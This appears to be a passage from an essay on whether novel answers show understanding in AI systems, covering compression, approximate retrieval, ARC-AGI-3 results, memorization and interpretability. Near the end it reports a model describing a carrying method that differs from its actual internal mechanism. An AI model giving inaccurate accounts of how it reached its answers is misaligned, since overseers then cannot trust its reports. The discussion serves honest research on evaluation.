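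A network with B bits of parameters can produce at most 2^B different tables of answers, while N questions with k-bit answers have 2^(kN) possible tables. If kN is much larger than B, the network can reproduce only the tiny fraction of tables that have a short description. High accuracy over a class of tasks much larger than the system's storage therefore implies compression, and compression requires a rule of some kind. One novel answer does not imply compression, because the system might have stored answers to the few questions that people usually ask.

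Some researchers equate understanding with compression. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system without neural networks that solves grid puzzles by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples. It scored 13% on the public test of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of such puzzles.

But a compact rule can be wrong. A system might add column by column and carry a 1 only if the two digits in the previous column add up to 10 or more, not counting any carry into that column. This rule takes only a few lines of code, and it misses every carry that has to pass through a column whose digits add up to 9. For 10,047 + 10,055, it gives 20,002 instead of 20,102. It still gets about 83% of random five-digit pairs right, but only about 40% of 20-digit pairs.

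No search would find near-duplicates of this system's right answers, and those answers come from a general rule. But the system cannot add. So even when novelty and high accuracy are good evidence of some rule, they leave uncertain how far the rule extends.

### Approximate retrieval and altered rules

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model builds its answer word by word from patterns that fit the prompt, so the answer may match nothing in the training data. On this view, novelty is a normal by-product of retrieval and not evidence of reasoning.

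Kambhampati's group tested the idea with Blocksworld, a classic exercise in planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. They replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words but kept the logic. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and very few of the disguised ones. In 2024 they reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. The drop suggests that familiar wording helped a lot, but the 53% is hard to explain if the model could only retrieve plans that looked similar.

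Other tests change the rules so that the remembered answer is wrong. In base 9, for example, 7 + 5 is written 13, and a system that recalls the usual sum will answer 12. Wu and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 was much less accurate in base 9 than in base 10, although the method is the same. Most people who understand addition would also make more mistakes in base 9, so such a drop does not prove a lack of understanding. High accuracy under the new rule is more informative, because recalling the old answers would lead to mistakes.

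Some of the problems in *TheoPhysEval* are of this kind. On the black-hole problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, both with web search, used the published formulas for five dimensions without adapting them to four. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its initial data from a related paper instead of the prompt, a mistake it did not make without web search. One would expect these errors from approximate retrieval. Astra, with the same web access, solved both problems.

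*PHYRD* (2026) makes the comparison more systematic. It has 63 problems that ask for the derivation of a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions and state what differs from the source. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets would help show how much the model relies on published derivations, provided the altered problems are not simply harder.

One objection to Kambhampati's view is that "approximate retrieval" can describe anything. A child who learns to carry digits from worked examples and applies the method to new numbers is, in a sense, retrieving the method. If that counts, then models that solve open problems are retrieving too, and the term no longer distinguishes retrieval from reasoning. The view is testable only if it limits how far an answer can be from its sources. It could predict, for example, that accuracy falls steadily as problems become less similar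 to the training data, as it did for the protein-ligand models.

Kambhampati also proposes LLM-Modulo, a way to get reliable answers from a model that only retrieves. The model suggests plans, and a separate program checks them. Suppose each suggestion has a 2% chance of being right and the checker never makes a mistake. After 200 independent suggestions, the chance of finding a right plan is 98%. That capability belongs to the combination of model and checker, since the model alone is still wrong 98% of the time.

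### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

A different approach is to measure how a system acquires a skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task does not show intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. We do infer intelligence when a person plays chess well, since nobody is born knowing chess and a good player must have learned it through a general ability to learn. The inference fails for a program that reached the same level in another way. Novel answers raise the same problem, because we are used to hearing them from people.

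Chollet proposes to measure the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and averages, his formula for a task that the system has learned is

efficiency = generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty measures how much the test requires beyond what the system could learn from its practice. Suppose two systems with no prior knowledge reach the same accuracy on the same difficult test. If one practised on a million problems and the other on 100, the second is 10,000 times as efficient, although their answers may be equally novel. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency but accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence.

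Chollet's ARC benchmarks put the idea into practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

The designers also tested novelty using program length. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If the separate programs have 100 lines each, the pair fails when a joint program needs 100 lines or fewer. This test can detect shared logic between games that look nothing alike.

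Frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. By autumn the best ones were close to 100%:

| Model | Standard set-up | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

These figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only what it writes in its notes. OpenAI's and Google's higher scores come from an adapter that lets a model use its developer's memory features. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. A low score can therefore reflect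 the set-up rather than a lack of ability.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with moving guards, it built a navigation program, added the rules of combat and patrol, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Such predictions are better evidence of a working model of the game than a novel solution, because a wrong rule would soon produce a wrong prediction.

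Whether Astra learns efficiently in Chollet's sense is less clear, because counting actions measures only the experience within a game. Practice on similar games during training counts as experience too, and outsiders don't know how much of it the commercial models had. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on the solutions. New test items then require little adaptation, even if none duplicates a training task. The paper suggests that this happened with the older grid puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

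A system built on an open model provides somewhat clearer evidence. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test hypotheses about a game in short bursts of actions, then save the confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. The best submission scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, so whatever the agents learned about those games came from playing them, though the underlying model may have seen many similar games in its original training.

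ARC Prize does not take Astra's score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Its next benchmark, which it plans to release in early 2027, is meant to require new ideas.

### How memory can help with new cases

The argument from novelty treats memory and generalization as opposites. But in 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a learner may have to memorize to generalize well. Much real data has a long tail of many rare kinds that together make up a substantial share of the whole.

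Suppose half of all photographs show rare kinds of object, and there are 10,000 such kinds, all equally common. A training set of 20,000 photographs will contain one example of each rare kind on average, and about 37% of the rare kinds will appear exactly once. The learner can't distinguish a typical lone example from a mislabelled one. If it ignores all lone examples, it won't learn to recognise those kinds, which make up about 18% of new photographs. If it memorizes them, it can recognise the next photograph of the same kind. A memorized mistake does little harm, since few new photographs will resemble it.

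Feldman and Zhang later tested this on image classifiers. Removing the training images that the classifiers had memorized lowered accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random. A correct answer about a new photograph can therefore be a real generalization and still depend on a single training image.

A language model can also generalize better by looking things up. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a trained model and ran it over its own training text. For every position, they stored an embedding of the preceding words together with the word that came next. When predicting a new word, their system finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to the current one. Each context votes for the word that followed it, with a weight of e^(−distance). The system then mixes the vote with the model's own prediction:

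p(word) = λ · p(word, from the neighbours) + (1 − λ) · p(word, from the model)

The best value of λ was 0.25. In an invented example, the text "Dickens is the author of" has just three neighbours, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. The next word is "Bleak" in the two closest and "a" in the third. The vote gives "Bleak" a probability of 91%. If the model alone gave it 10%, the mixture gives it about 30%.

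The lookup reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 on Wikipedia articles outside the model's training data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The gain required no new training data. It was greatest for rare patterns such as names and facts, as one would expect from Feldman's argument.

Khandelwal and colleagues also replaced the embedding lookup with an n-gram model, and perplexity improved by only about 0.2. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the model's ability to place similar contexts close together, including contexts it had never seen. That ability is a form of generalization, so a system that retrieves its answers may still be generalizing.

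### Evidence beyond novelty

Better evidence of understanding would start with consistent success across variations of a problem. Random variations may not be enough, since the faulty addition rule gets 83% of random five-digit pairs right. A tester who suspects a shortcut should choose cases where the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, such as sums with a carry through a 9, which the faulty rule always gets wrong. Similarly, physicists could give Astra the black-hole problem in different dimensions and check whether its answers change as they should.

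Transfer to other tasks would show that the system can use the same knowledge in a different way. A system that understands addition should also find the missing number in 10,047 + ? = 20,102 and spot the error in a wrong sum. Success on new items does not guarantee such transfer. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on murder mysteries raised its score on unseen mysteries of the same type but not on other detective stories.

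Researchers can also address Block's question of how a system produces its answers by looking for the mechanism inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the approximate size of the sum, another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the usual method of carrying the 1, which is correct arithmetic but not the mechanism the researchers had found.

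Knowing the mechanism can also help predict errors. If a model finds a sum by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, it will get the sum wrong when the estimate is too far off to show which number ending in that digit is correct. Testers can look for such cases instead of sampling at random. Tracing a research calculation with thousands of steps is much harder than tracing a two-digit sum, so for results like Astra's the evidence still comes mainly from varying the problem and testing for transfer.
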